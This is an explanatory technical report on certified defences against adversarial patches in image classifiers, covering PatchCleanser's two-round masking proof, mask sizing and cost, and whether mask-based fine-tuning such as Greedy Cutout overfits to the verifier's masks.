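# Overfitting to verification masks in networks trained for certified robustness

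## What are a robustness certificate and a verification mask?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign" to a picture. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind to a given picture can alter its label. Some verifiers (programs that search for such proofs) cover parts of the picture with a fixed set of squares, called verification masks, and check that the label stays the same every time. Engineers know the set in advance, so they can train a network on the same squares the verifier will use. This raises the share of pictures with a certificate, sometimes enormously. The network may have become more robust, or it may have overfit to the verification masks, meaning it has become good at classifying pictures with those particular squares on them and little else.

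### From attacks to proofs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a very small change to the pixels that would make the network mislabel each one. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. In one set of examples, the network labelled altered photographs of unrelated things "ostrich". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

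A faint change to every pixel is difficult to make in the physical world, because the attacker would have to get between the camera and the network. It is easier to place a sticker in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a small printable image over many scenes, positions and rotations, so that the same print would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. Their network labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and after they placed the sticker on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99%. Such a patch is plainly visible, and the attacker can change the pixels within a small region in any way but cannot change any others.

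Defences followed quickly, but most were supported only by tests against the attacks known at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradients, the slopes that an attacker's search follows, without removing the weak spots themselves. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The three researchers note that a defender has to rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works.

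Patch defences have also proved much weaker against attacks that adapt to them. Local Gradient Smoothing, for example, dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) measured 78% accuracy for it under a standard attack with a 42-by-42-pixel patch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account. More recently, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences and found that adaptive attacks can still get past existing methods to a substantial degree.

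Li, Xie and Li (2020) write in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, that researchers turned to proofs because of this endless competition, since a proof holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. They used interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, and repeated the calculation for every possible patch position. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method certified 91.6% of test images against a 2-by-2-pixel patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, their best network certified only 30.3% against a 5-by-5 patch, and it labelled only 47.8% correctly without an attack. They thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. A year later, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) used masks to certify 62.1%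 of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% labelled correctly without an attack.

### What a certificate covers

Every certificate refers to a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. The usual threat model for patches allows any content in one square of at most a given size, at any position. Let x be the picture and r an array that is 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The attacker can produce any picture of the form r⊙x + (1 − r)⊙x′, where x′ is an arbitrary picture and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the result matches x outside the patch and x′ inside it. A certificate for x is a proof that the classifier gives every such picture the same label as x. It covers patches of any shape that fit inside the square, but not a larger patch, a second patch, or a faint change to the whole picture.

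Researchers evaluate a classifier by running the verifier on a set of labelled test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of those pictures that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies. Natural accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly when there is no attack.

Suppose a test set has ten pictures. Without an attack, the classifier labels nine correctly and mislabels the tenth, a cat, as a dog, so its natural accuracy is 9/10, or 90%. The verifier proves for seven pictures that no allowed patch can change the label. Six of these are correctly labeled, and the seventh is the cat. The cat's certificate is valid but doesn't count toward certified accuracy because the label is wrong, so certified accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. Suppose an attack on the three correctly labeled pictures without a proof finds a patch that changes the label of one but fails on the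 other two. Those two may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak. The true share of pictures that stay correctly labeled under every allowed patch is therefore between 60% and 80%.

Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and its tightness depends on the verifier. Li and colleagues point out that a proof can fail either because the network is not robust or because the verifier is too loose to certify it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) writes certified robustness as a function of the network, the perturbation size and the certification method, so changing the method can change the result for the same network. For the same reason, a rise in certified accuracy after training may mean that the network resists more attacks, or only that its resistance has become easier to prove with that method.

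Masking defences involve two classifiers, the base network and the defended classifier. The defended classifier, which the certificate applies to, combines the base network with a procedure that applies masks, compares the resulting labels and chooses a final label. Researchers can measure natural accuracy on either classifier, so two papers can use "clean accuracy" for different quantities. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normally trained network labelled 99.2% of German traffic signs correctly on its own and 96.1% inside the defence. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines "clean accuracy" as accuracy with the defence switched on.

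The certificates also concern clean, labelled test pictures. Xiang and colleagues treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how well the defence will work in use, and they guarantee nothing about any individual picture outside the test set. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, studied the standard masking check with the network's own label in place of the unknown true one. They proved that if a clean picture passes this check, no copy of it that carries a successful patch can also pass. They designed a more elaborate masking scheme to get around this limitation.

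### Three things called a mask

In PatchCleanser, a mask is an array of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the picture. Multiplying the picture by the mask blanks out the pixels under the zeros. A set of masks is a covering mask set if every patch position in the threat model lies wholly under at least one of them. Saxena and colleagues, for example, defend 32-by-32 pictures against a 5-by-5 patch with 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, laid out on a six-by-six grid at steps of 5. Along either side of the picture, a patch starts at most 4 pixels after the start of some mask, so its 5 pixels fit within that mask's 9. The verifier tries the masks singly and in pairs, which makes 666 combinations. If the network labels the picture correctly under all of them, a short proof guarantees a correct label against every allowed patch. In this report, "verification mask" means a square mask of this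 sort unless otherwise qualified.

Other researchers use masks within the network itself. Pruning removes weights or neurons that a trained network can do without, and a binary mask records which ones stay. Pruning can also help with certification. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022), it tightened the bounds that a verifier could compute, and a pruning rule aimed at unstable neurons (those that the verifier cannot determine to be on or off) did better than existing rules. This kind of mask is part of the network, not the verification procedure, although engineers may choose it with verification in mind.

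A mask can also be an annotation, a region that a person has marked as irrelevant. In *Robustar* (2022), the user brushes out pixels that look like a misleading cue. Training then continues on each original image and a copy with random noise in the marked area, and penalises the network when its outputs for the two differ. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) includes a version with interval bounds, in which only the marked pixels may vary and training minimises an upper bound on the loss that this variation can cause. A proof here would establish that changes to the marked region do not change the network's prediction, even if the person marked the wrong region.

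The three uses have little in common technically, but in each one somebody fixes a mask, optimises a network with it in place, and hopes that the resulting good behaviour extends beyond that mask.

### What overfitting to the masks would mean

"Overfitting to verification masks" is not an established term. The evidence comes from research on masking defences, interval bounds, pruning and learning from annotations. Most of that research was about other questions, so describing its results as overfitting is an interpretation.

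A network that overfits in the ordinary sense does well on the pictures it trained on and worse on new ones, and researchers detect this by holding some pictures back for testing. Robustness can suffer from overfitting too. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures, makes networks less robust on test pictures if it runs too long, and *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) contains measurements in which their certified robustness drops as well. Certified accuracy is already measured on test pictures, but this does not reveal overfitting to masks because the masks are the same in training and testing.

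A network overfits to verification masks if it improves on the verifier's masks but the improvement does not carry over to other masks, other patches or the base network. This does not make a certificate false, because a correct proof holds however the network arrived at its labels. Someone who always runs the full defence against exactly the stated patch can ignore the overfitting. It matters to people who read certified accuracy as a measure of general robustness, who expect patches of another size or shape, or who want to drop the masking procedure because it can take hundreds of runs of the network per picture.

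Testing for other masks means certifying the network with a covering set it did not train on. Saha and colleagues trained on masks from three-by-three and six-by-six grids, then certified with four-by-four and five-by-five grids. Certified accuracy improved on the new grids too. This was a fairly easy test because the new masks were also blank squares, with sizes between the two used in training. Masks with another shape or without blank pixels would be a harder test.

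A test on other patches can follow an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who trained networks against squares and certified them against other shapes with about the same number of pixels. With 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. On MNIST, it dropped from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. Chiang and colleagues trained these networks with interval bounds and without masks, so the figures illustrate the test but can't be used to predict how a network tuned on masks would perform.

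The condition on the base network is the hardest of the three to satisfy, because the network must classify patched images correctly without the help of masks. Saxena and colleagues measured two networks before and after training on the verifier's masks. For a small convolutional network, certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%, while the base network's accuracy under adversarial patches fell from 76.1% to 70.0%. For ResNet-50, which is larger, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and base accuracy under attack rose from 76.6% to 80.7%. They trained each network once and tested on 2,000 pictures, so neither change in base accuracy is strong evidence. Still, certified accuracy rose by more than fifty points in both networks, while base accuracy under attack changed by only a few points, and in opposite directions.

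## How does covering parts of an image prove that no patch can change the answer?

A mask that covers an attacker's entire patch removes the attack. Let x be the original picture, x′ the copy with the patch, and c a mask that covers the patch. Then x′⊙c = x⊙c, because the two pictures differ only inside the patch and c sets those pixels to zero in both. The network therefore returns the same label for both masked pictures. But the patch could be anywhere, so the defender doesn't know which of the masks is c.

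### Why one round of masks is not enough

McCoyd, Park and colleagues built a defence on this idea in *Minority Reports Defense* (2020). For 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and a 5-by-5 patch, they slid a 7-by-7 square across the image one pixel at a time and recorded the network's label at each of the 484 positions. Unless the patch is close to the edge, nine neighbouring positions hide it completely. If the network can still classify the digit with a square covered, it gives the true label at all nine, and the defence detects the attack from this small cluster of labels that differ from the rest. It then raises an alarm but does not return a label. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can keep the alarm on permanently, which is a serious problem for a system such as a car with no human driver to take over.

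To recover the label, the defender must decide which masked picture to trust. Xiang and Mittal, in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a dog photo with a patch in the upper left corner. The network returns "dog" when a mask covers that corner, but "cat" or "fox" when the mask is elsewhere and leaves the patch in view. A majority vote would fail because most masks miss the patch. Trusting the minority label is no safer, since an attacker who knows the masks can look for a patch that produces several different wrong labels.

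PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second round. The defended classifier first runs the base network once for each mask in the covering set. Call the number of masks N. The algorithm finds the most common of the N labels and makes a list of the masks that led to any other label. It then chooses its answer in one of three ways:

- Case I: all N labels agree, and the algorithm returns that label.
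- Case II: some labels differ from the majority. The algorithm takes a mask from the list, leaves it on the picture, adds each of the N masks in turn and runs the network again. If all N of these doubly masked pictures get the same label, the algorithm returns it. If not, it discards the mask and tries the next one on the list.
- Case III: the list runs out, and the algorithm returns the majority label from the first round.

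One of the N second masks is identical to the first, and adding it changes nothing. So if the second-round labels all agree, they agree on the label that the first mask gave.

Suppose there are nine masks, and the network labels the masked dog photograph "cat" seven times, "fox" once and "dog" once. The algorithm first tests the mask that gave "fox" by adding second masks. When the second mask covers the upper left corner, it hides the patch and the network returns "dog". Adding the "fox" mask again changes nothing, so the network still returns "fox". Because the labels disagree, the algorithm discards this mask. It then tests the mask that gave "dog". This mask already covers the patch, so the second masks only hide more of an ordinary photograph of a dog. If the network returns "dog" all nine times, so does the algorithm.

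### The proof

The verifier works on the clean picture x and its true label y. Writing f for the base network, it checks that

f(x⊙mᵢ⊙mⱼ) = y for every pair of masks mᵢ and mⱼ in the set,

including the pairs in which both masks are the same, which amount to a single mask. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. They prove that if it holds, and the masks form a covering set, the defended classifier returns y for every picture the attacker can make from x.

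To see why, take any patched copy x′. The masks form a covering set, so at least one of them, c, hides the patch. Adding a second mask m keeps the patch hidden, so x′⊙c⊙m = x⊙c⊙m. The verifier has already checked x⊙c⊙m, so f(x′⊙c⊙m) = y for every mask m in the set. This means the network gives the patched picture its true label whenever c is one of the two masks, which is enough to deal with all three cases.

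In Case I, all the first-round labels agree. The mask c is in the first round and produces y, so they are all y.

In Case II, the algorithm returns a first mask's label only if every second mask produces the same label. One of those second masks is c, and adding c always produces the true label y, whatever the patch contains. The returned label must therefore be y, whichever first mask the algorithm was testing.

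In Case III, suppose the majority label is wrong. Then c, which produced y in the first round, is one of the masks whose labels differ from the majority. Adding any second mask to c also produces y, so the algorithm would have returned y in Case II and never reached Case III. This is a contradiction, so the majority label must be y.

The proof doesn't depend on any property of the base network, so the algorithm is easy to reuse. *PatchCURE* (2023), by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, applies it to a network's intermediate features as well as to images, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) uses it in a defence for images with several correct labels.

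The certificate doesn't depend on the exact form of the second round either. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster version that takes two masks with different labels, applies both together and eliminates one of them according to the result. This never eliminates the mask c, because any pair that includes c produces y. The certification condition and certified accuracy therefore stay the same, while the worst-case running time grows in proportion to N instead of N². But the faster version is slightly less accurate on clean pictures, because it needs less evidence to accept a stray label.

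### How large the masks are and how many checks they need

The proof depends on the covering condition, and this determines how large the masks have to be. Consider one row of pixels. Let the patch be p pixels wide and let the masks start at 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is called the stride. A patch that starts at pixel s − 1 begins one pixel too early for the second mask, so the first mask has to cover it. The patch ends at pixel s + p − 2, and since counting starts from 0, the first mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide. No other patch position needs a wider mask, because a patch never starts more than s − 1 pixels after the start of the nearest mask to its left. The width of the mask is therefore

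w = p + s − 1.

The same argument applies to columns, so a square mask of this width works in two dimensions.

In practice, an engineer chooses the number of masks and calculates the stride from that. In a row of n pixels, a patch can start at n − p + 1 places, and each mask fully covers patches that start at s of them. With k masks along each side, the stride is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. If the last mask would run over the edge, the algorithm moves it back so that it ends at the edge.

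Saha and colleagues use pictures 224 pixels wide and a patch of 39 by 39 pixels, about 3% of the area. The patch has 224 − 39 + 1 = 186 possible starting points along each side. With three masks per side, the stride is 186/3 = 62 and each mask is 39 + 62 − 1 = 100 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 62 and 124, and the last one ends at the edge of the picture. With six masks per side, the stride is 31 and the width is 69.

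Three masks per side make nine masks, and six per side make 36. The order of two masks doesn't affect the masked picture, so N masks give N(N − 1)/2 different pairs plus N single masks, for a total of N(N + 1)/2 checks. That is 45 checks for nine masks and 666 for 36.

Using fewer masks saves time, but each one hides more of the picture. Two of the 100-pixel masks can cover 40% of it, while two of the 69-pixel masks cover at most 19%. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a patch covering 2% of the pixels. With four masks, the defended classifier took 79 milliseconds per picture and had a certified accuracy of 44.3%. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds, and certified accuracy rose to 62.2%. The same network without the defence takes about 17 milliseconds.

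Other threat models need other covering sets, but the proof stays the same. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, from a strip one pixel high to a 22-by-22 square. They showed that every such rectangle fits inside one of six shapes, and built masks for all six. For example, a patch 10 pixels high and 50 wide fits inside a shape of 12 by 83. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could only use a square of the same area. Against two separate patches, each mask in the proof becomes a pair of masks, so the verifier must cover up to four squares at once. Certified accuracy against two 1% squares was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

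The defender also has to choose the patch size in advance. Overestimating it is safe but lowers certified accuracy, because the masks become larger than necessary.

### The original results

Xiang and colleagues tested three base networks, ResNet, ViT and ResMLP, with 36 masks, after training all three on pictures with random squares blanked out. ResNet is a convolutional network, ViT is a transformer that splits the picture into blocks, and ResMLP mixes information between blocks with simpler layers.

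| Pictures and patch size | Base network | Natural accuracy of an ordinary network, no defence | Natural accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% of pixels | ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet, 2% of pixels | ViT | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 2% of pixels | ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% of pixels | ResNet | 98.3% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
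| CIFAR-10, 2.4% of pixels | ViT | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% of pixels | ResMLP | 97.8% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The defence lowers natural accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. Certified accuracy is much lower than natural accuracy, especially on ImageNet, because a certificate requires the right label in all 666 checks, while natural accuracy requires only that the algorithm's final label for the clean picture be right.

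Part of the gap arises because PatchCleanser must give the correct label, while a detection defence only has to raise an alarm. Xiang and colleagues also ran one such defence, *Minority Reports*, on ImageNet with the same masks. At its most sensitive setting, it was guaranteed to detect an attack on 74.3% of the pictures, but at settings where its natural accuracy was around 84%, the figure was close to PatchCleanser's.

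Later defences use other mask sets. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks and reports 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Its algorithm settles disagreements by counting how often each label appears. The proof above does not extend to this rule, because the attacker can influence the count through every mask that leaves part of the patch visible.

### Why rare mistakes matter

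A picture loses its certificate if the network gets even one of the 666 checks wrong. Suppose the network is right on 99.9% of doubly masked pictures and its mistakes are independent. It would then certify only 0.999⁶⁶⁶, or about 51%, of pictures. With 45 checks, the same error rate would certify about 96%. To certify 90% of pictures with 666 checks, the network could make only about one mistake in 6,300 checks.

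Real mistakes are not independent, so the share of pictures that get a certificate depends on how the mistakes cluster. With the average error kept at 0.1%, that share can be anywhere from 33.4% to 99.9%. It is highest when all the mistakes fall on the same few pictures, which fail every check. It is lowest when no picture fails more than one check, because 66.6% of pictures then lose their certificate.

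The error rate also depends on the size of the masks, so more checks don't necessarily mean fewer certificates. Saha and colleagues certified a ViT on ImageNet against the 39-pixel patch with both mask sets from the worked example. The 36 smaller masks involve almost fifteen times as many checks as the nine large ones, but each check was easier, and certified accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.1%.

The errors cluster partly by mask position. Saxena and colleagues applied single masks to pictures of traffic signs and measured the errors of a small network with ordinary training. Masks near the border led to errors on about 3% of the pictures, while the four masks over the centre led to errors on 50% to 59%. The symbol that distinguishes one sign from another is usually in the middle. With the digits covered, the speed limits 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in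 the test received a certificate. The network's overall certified accuracy was therefore only 1.7%, mostly because of the few masks over the centre.

Mistakes are also concentrated in certain pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures with larger objects were generally easier to certify, as expected, since a mask can completely cover a small object. Results varied by subject too. They certified every test picture of a hamster or an African hunting dog, but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.

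Saha and colleagues examined individual failures and found two kinds. In some images, a pair of masks hid the whole object, and they consider such images impossible to certify with that mask set. In others, enough of the object was visible to identify it, but the network got it wrong. A better network could avoid this second kind of failure, so tuning on masked images can raise certified accuracy in these cases.

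Networks that do about equally well on clean pictures can differ a lot in how well they tolerate masks. Xiang and colleagues tested a ResNet and a ViT on ImageNet. Before any training on masked pictures, the ResNet had a natural accuracy of 81.1% inside the defence and a certified accuracy of 41.6%, while the ViT had 83.6% and 59.4%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the ViT's greater tolerance of missing pixels.

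All 666 checks use masked versions of the clean picture, with no patch present. The proof accounts for the patch by showing that one of the masks would remove it, so the certificate holds even if the base network would misclassify the patched picture without a mask. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an attack that tried ten patch positions per picture reduced an undefended ViT to 0% accuracy, while they could certify 63.6% of the same pictures for a ViT inside the defence. For a given set of pictures and masks, certified accuracy depends entirely on how well the base network recognises the masked clean pictures.

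## How is a trained network tuned to pass the mask check?

Engineers can raise certified accuracy without changing the verifier by training the base network to recognise partly masked pictures. They usually start from a network that already classifies ordinary pictures well. They cover parts of its training pictures, keep the labels, and continue training for a few epochs (passes through the training set). This is called post-tuning. The certificates remain valid because the proof does not depend on how the network got its weights.

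The methods differ mainly in which parts of the picture they cover. Training lowers a loss, in this case −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. An engineer can draw masks at random and lower the average loss, or search for the masks with the highest loss on each picture and train on those. The search is closer to what the verifier checks, since a picture loses its certificate if even one of 666 labels is wrong. If a picture fails under only one pair of the 36 masks, a random draw hits that pair about once in 650 tries, so ten epochs with one draw per picture would almost certainly miss it.

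### Feature masks and random squares

A form of worst-case tuning existed before PatchCleanser. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, 17 by 17 pixels in one of its main models. A small patch can therefore corrupt only a small window in the grid of features. Each feature adds some evidence for every label. The defence masks features rather than pixels. For each label, it blanks the window with the most evidence for that label and adds up the remaining evidence.

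For every window that a patch could corrupt, the verifier assumes that the attacker wipes out the true label's evidence there and that the defence then blanks the strongest remaining window. It certifies the picture if, in every case, the evidence left for the true label still exceeds the maximum possible for any other label. A network that relies on one spot does badly in this check.

Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks normally and then for 20 more epochs with a 6-by-6 mask over the features that gave the most evidence for the true label, so that the networks had to rely on other features. Certified accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.0% on ImageNet, from 31.7% to 47.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 86.7% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The extra epochs alone might account for some of the gain, but probably not for the near-doubling on ImageNet, where natural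 accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

In these tests, the tuning mask was the same size as the verifier's. The width of the mask window, in features, is (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the region that each feature depends on, and s the distance between neighbouring regions. For the 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, this gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6. The tuned networks also certified 32.3% of ImageNet images against a 1% patch and 19.7% against a 3% patch, for which the windows are 5 and 7 features wide. But Xiang and colleagues report results without tuning only for the 6-feature window, so their figures don't show how much of the gain was specific to that size.

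For PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues returned to random masks, using Cutout, a standard technique that blanks out random squares in training pictures. They placed two 128-by-128-pixel squares on pictures 224 pixels wide. For the smaller datasets, they took networks already trained on ImageNet and adapted them for ten epochs, with or without the squares. The table shows certified accuracy without and with Cutout. Flowers-102 contains 102 kinds of flower, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.

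| Pictures and patch size | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
| Flowers-102, 2% | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

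The gains on SVHN are very large, and they can't come from memorising the verifier's masks. For a 2% patch, for example, the verifier's 36 masks are 64 pixels wide, so each random square has four times the area of a verification mask. The square can also land anywhere, even partly outside the picture. The networks learned to cope with missing pixels in general, or at least with large blank squares.

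This recipe is now a common starting point. Lyu and colleagues tuned all their networks with the same Cutout before certifying them with their own single-round masks.

### Greedy Cutout

Saha and colleagues proposed training on the pair of verification masks that gives the highest loss for each picture, to reduce the failures in which enough of the object was still visible to identify it. Finding the exact pair would take 45 runs of the network per picture with nine masks and 666 with 36 masks. The worst pair also changes as the network learns, so they would have to repeat the search throughout training.

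Their method, Greedy Cutout, approximates the worst pair by choosing one mask at a time:

1. Put each mask on the picture by itself, run the network, and keep the mask with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the others in turn, and keep the one that now gives the highest loss.
3. Train the network to give the true label to the picture with both masks.

This takes 9 + 8 = 17 runs with nine masks and 36 + 35 = 71 runs with 36 masks. The search can miss the worst pair. Suppose the network can identify a zebra from either its head or its hindquarters. Covering only one of them does little harm, so the first round may keep a mask over something else, even though covering both would hide everything useful.

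Even 71 runs per picture is a lot, so Saha and colleagues also built a version that uses both mask sets. For the 39-pixel patch, the first 100-pixel mask along one side covers pixels 0 to 99. Two of the 69-pixel masks cover the same range together, one from 0 to 68 and the other from 31 to 99. In two dimensions, four small masks therefore cover exactly the same area as one large mask.

In the first round, the algorithm tries the nine large masks and keeps the worst, *A*. It then tries the four small masks inside *A* and keeps the worst, *a*. In the second round, it leaves *a* on the picture and repeats both steps to find a large mask, *B*, and a small mask inside it, *b*. The network trains on two copies of the picture, one covered by *A* and *B* and the other by *a* and *b*.

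The two rounds take 9 + 4 = 13 runs each, or 26 in total. That is 42% fewer than the 45 runs of an exhaustive search with nine masks, and 96% fewer than the 666 runs with 36. One of the 26 is redundant because A already covers a, so applying both gives the same picture as A alone.

Saha and colleagues tuned each network for ten epochs and compared this combined version with PatchCleanser's random squares. The patch covered 3% of the pixels for ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% for the other datasets. Each cell gives certified accuracy with random squares, then with Greedy Cutout.

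| Pictures | ViT, nine masks | ViT, 36 masks | ResNet, nine masks | ResNet, 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5% → 57.7% | 58.1% → 62.3% | 45.8% → 51.2% | 50.9% → 56.6% |
| ImageNette | 94.0% → 95.5% | 96.6% → 97.3% | 91.6% → 93.7% | 93.9% → 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% → 87.5% | 87.9% → 92.0% | 73.0% → 79.2% | 77.8% → 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% → 66.0% | 69.1% → 74.5% | 45.9% → 53.9% | 52.6% → 61.0% |
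| SVHN | 52.9% → 63.3% | 67.5% → 76.8% | 43.4% → 54.5% | 55.5% → 67.5% |

Greedy Cutout did better than random squares in all twenty cells of the table. The gains are smallest on ImageNette, where few pictures were still failing, and largest on SVHN. These gains are in addition to those from random squares, so the total effect of tuning is larger than the table shows.

An independent test found a smaller advantage for Greedy Cutout. *PatchDEMUX* compared tuning methods for a ViT on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labels each. It measured certified average precision, which summarises how well a classifier finds the right labels without adding wrong ones. Every method tested improved this score by six to seven points, and Greedy Cutout was almost one point better than random squares.

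A more thorough search does not always produce a better network. With nine masks on ImageNet, exhaustive search and Greedy Cutout both gave a ResNet 51.6%. With 36 masks on CIFAR-100, exhaustive search gave a ViT 70.2%, while Greedy Cutout gave 74.3% with about a ninth of the search computation. Saha and colleagues had expected exhaustive search to be near-optimal. Perhaps the worst mask pairs too often hide the whole object, leaving the network nothing to learn from, but they did not test this.

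### Tuning on one mask set and certifying with another

Saha and colleagues also tuned networks on just one of the two mask sets and certified them with both. They were comparing the computation and accuracy of different strategies, but their results are also the closest available test of overfitting to a mask set. A network that has learned to handle only the masks used in tuning should lose its gain when the verifier uses the other set.

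The table shows certified accuracy for a ViT. The rows give the masks used in tuning, and the column headings give the number of masks used in certification. "Worst pairs" means mask pairs found by Greedy Cutout.

| Masks used in tuning | ImageNet, nine | ImageNet, 36 | CIFAR-10, nine | CIFAR-10, 36 | SVHN, nine | SVHN, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-pixel squares | 52.5% | 58.1% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 52.9% | 67.5% |
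| Random pairs from the nine | 52.7% | 56.7% | 83.0% | 88.3% | 53.0% | 67.1% |
| Random pairs from the 36 | 50.6% | 56.7% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Worst pairs from the nine | 58.3% | 61.2% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| Worst pairs from the 36 | 56.6% | 63.8% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 60.6% | 77.9% |

In certification with 36 masks on ImageNet, random squares gave 58.1%. Tuning on the worst pairs from the same 36 masks added 5.7 points, and tuning on the worst pairs from the nine larger masks added 3.1. A little over half of the gain therefore appeared even when the tuning masks differed from the verifier's, and the other 2.6 points depended on using the same masks. When the verifier used the nine masks, tuning on those nine added 5.8 points and tuning on the 36 added 4.1.

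Worst-pair tuning on the matching set did better than on the other set in 17 of 20 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. The comparisons cover two networks, five datasets and two ways of certifying. The median advantage was 1.6 points, and the largest was 5.4, for a ResNet on SVHN certified with 36 masks. The figures have no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but 17 out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance.

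The part of the gain that depends on the matching set fits the definition of overfitting to verification masks, although Saha and colleagues don't describe it that way. That part is usually the smaller share of the gain.

Every 69-pixel mask lies wholly inside one of the 100-pixel masks, so everything hidden by a pair of small masks is also hidden by some pair of large ones. A network tuned on the large masks is therefore tuned on harder pictures, yet on ImageNet it scored 2.6 points lower on the small-mask check than a network tuned on the small masks. The amount of picture hidden can't explain this gap. The network tuned on small masks may have benefited from more variety, since 36 masks offer 666 combinations and nine offer only 45. It may also have adapted to squares of one particular size in particular places.

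Another of their experiments gives some support to the second explanation. During tuning, they covered the parts of each picture that contribute most to the network's answer, as estimated by a method called Grad-CAM. For a ResNet on ImageNet certified with nine masks, this gave 46.9%, compared with 45.1% for random pairs of verification masks and 51.2% for Greedy Cutout. Saha and colleagues suspect that, besides hiding the object, the masks can mislead the network with their long straight edges. If they are right, some of the benefit of tuning comes from learning to ignore those edges, which would help little with masks of a different shape.

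### The verifier's masks against random positions

The exact positions of the verification masks don't seem to matter most, because networks tuned on those masks usually did worse than networks tuned on squares in random places. Saha and colleagues tuned one version each of ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) on random pairs from both mask sets, and another on PatchCleanser's random squares. Across all the patch sizes they tried on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, random squares did better in 36 of 48 comparisons, the verifier's own masks did better in ten, and two were ties. Most differences were below one point.

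So the difficulty of the mask pairs apparently matters more than whether the masks match the verifier's. The verifier's own masks helped only when the algorithm also looked for difficult pairs. With random pairs, tuning with the larger masks worked at least as well as tuning with the smaller ones in every column of the table above, even when the verifier used the smaller ones. On SVHN with 36 masks, for example, random pairs of large masks gave 67.1% and random pairs of small masks gave 61.3%.

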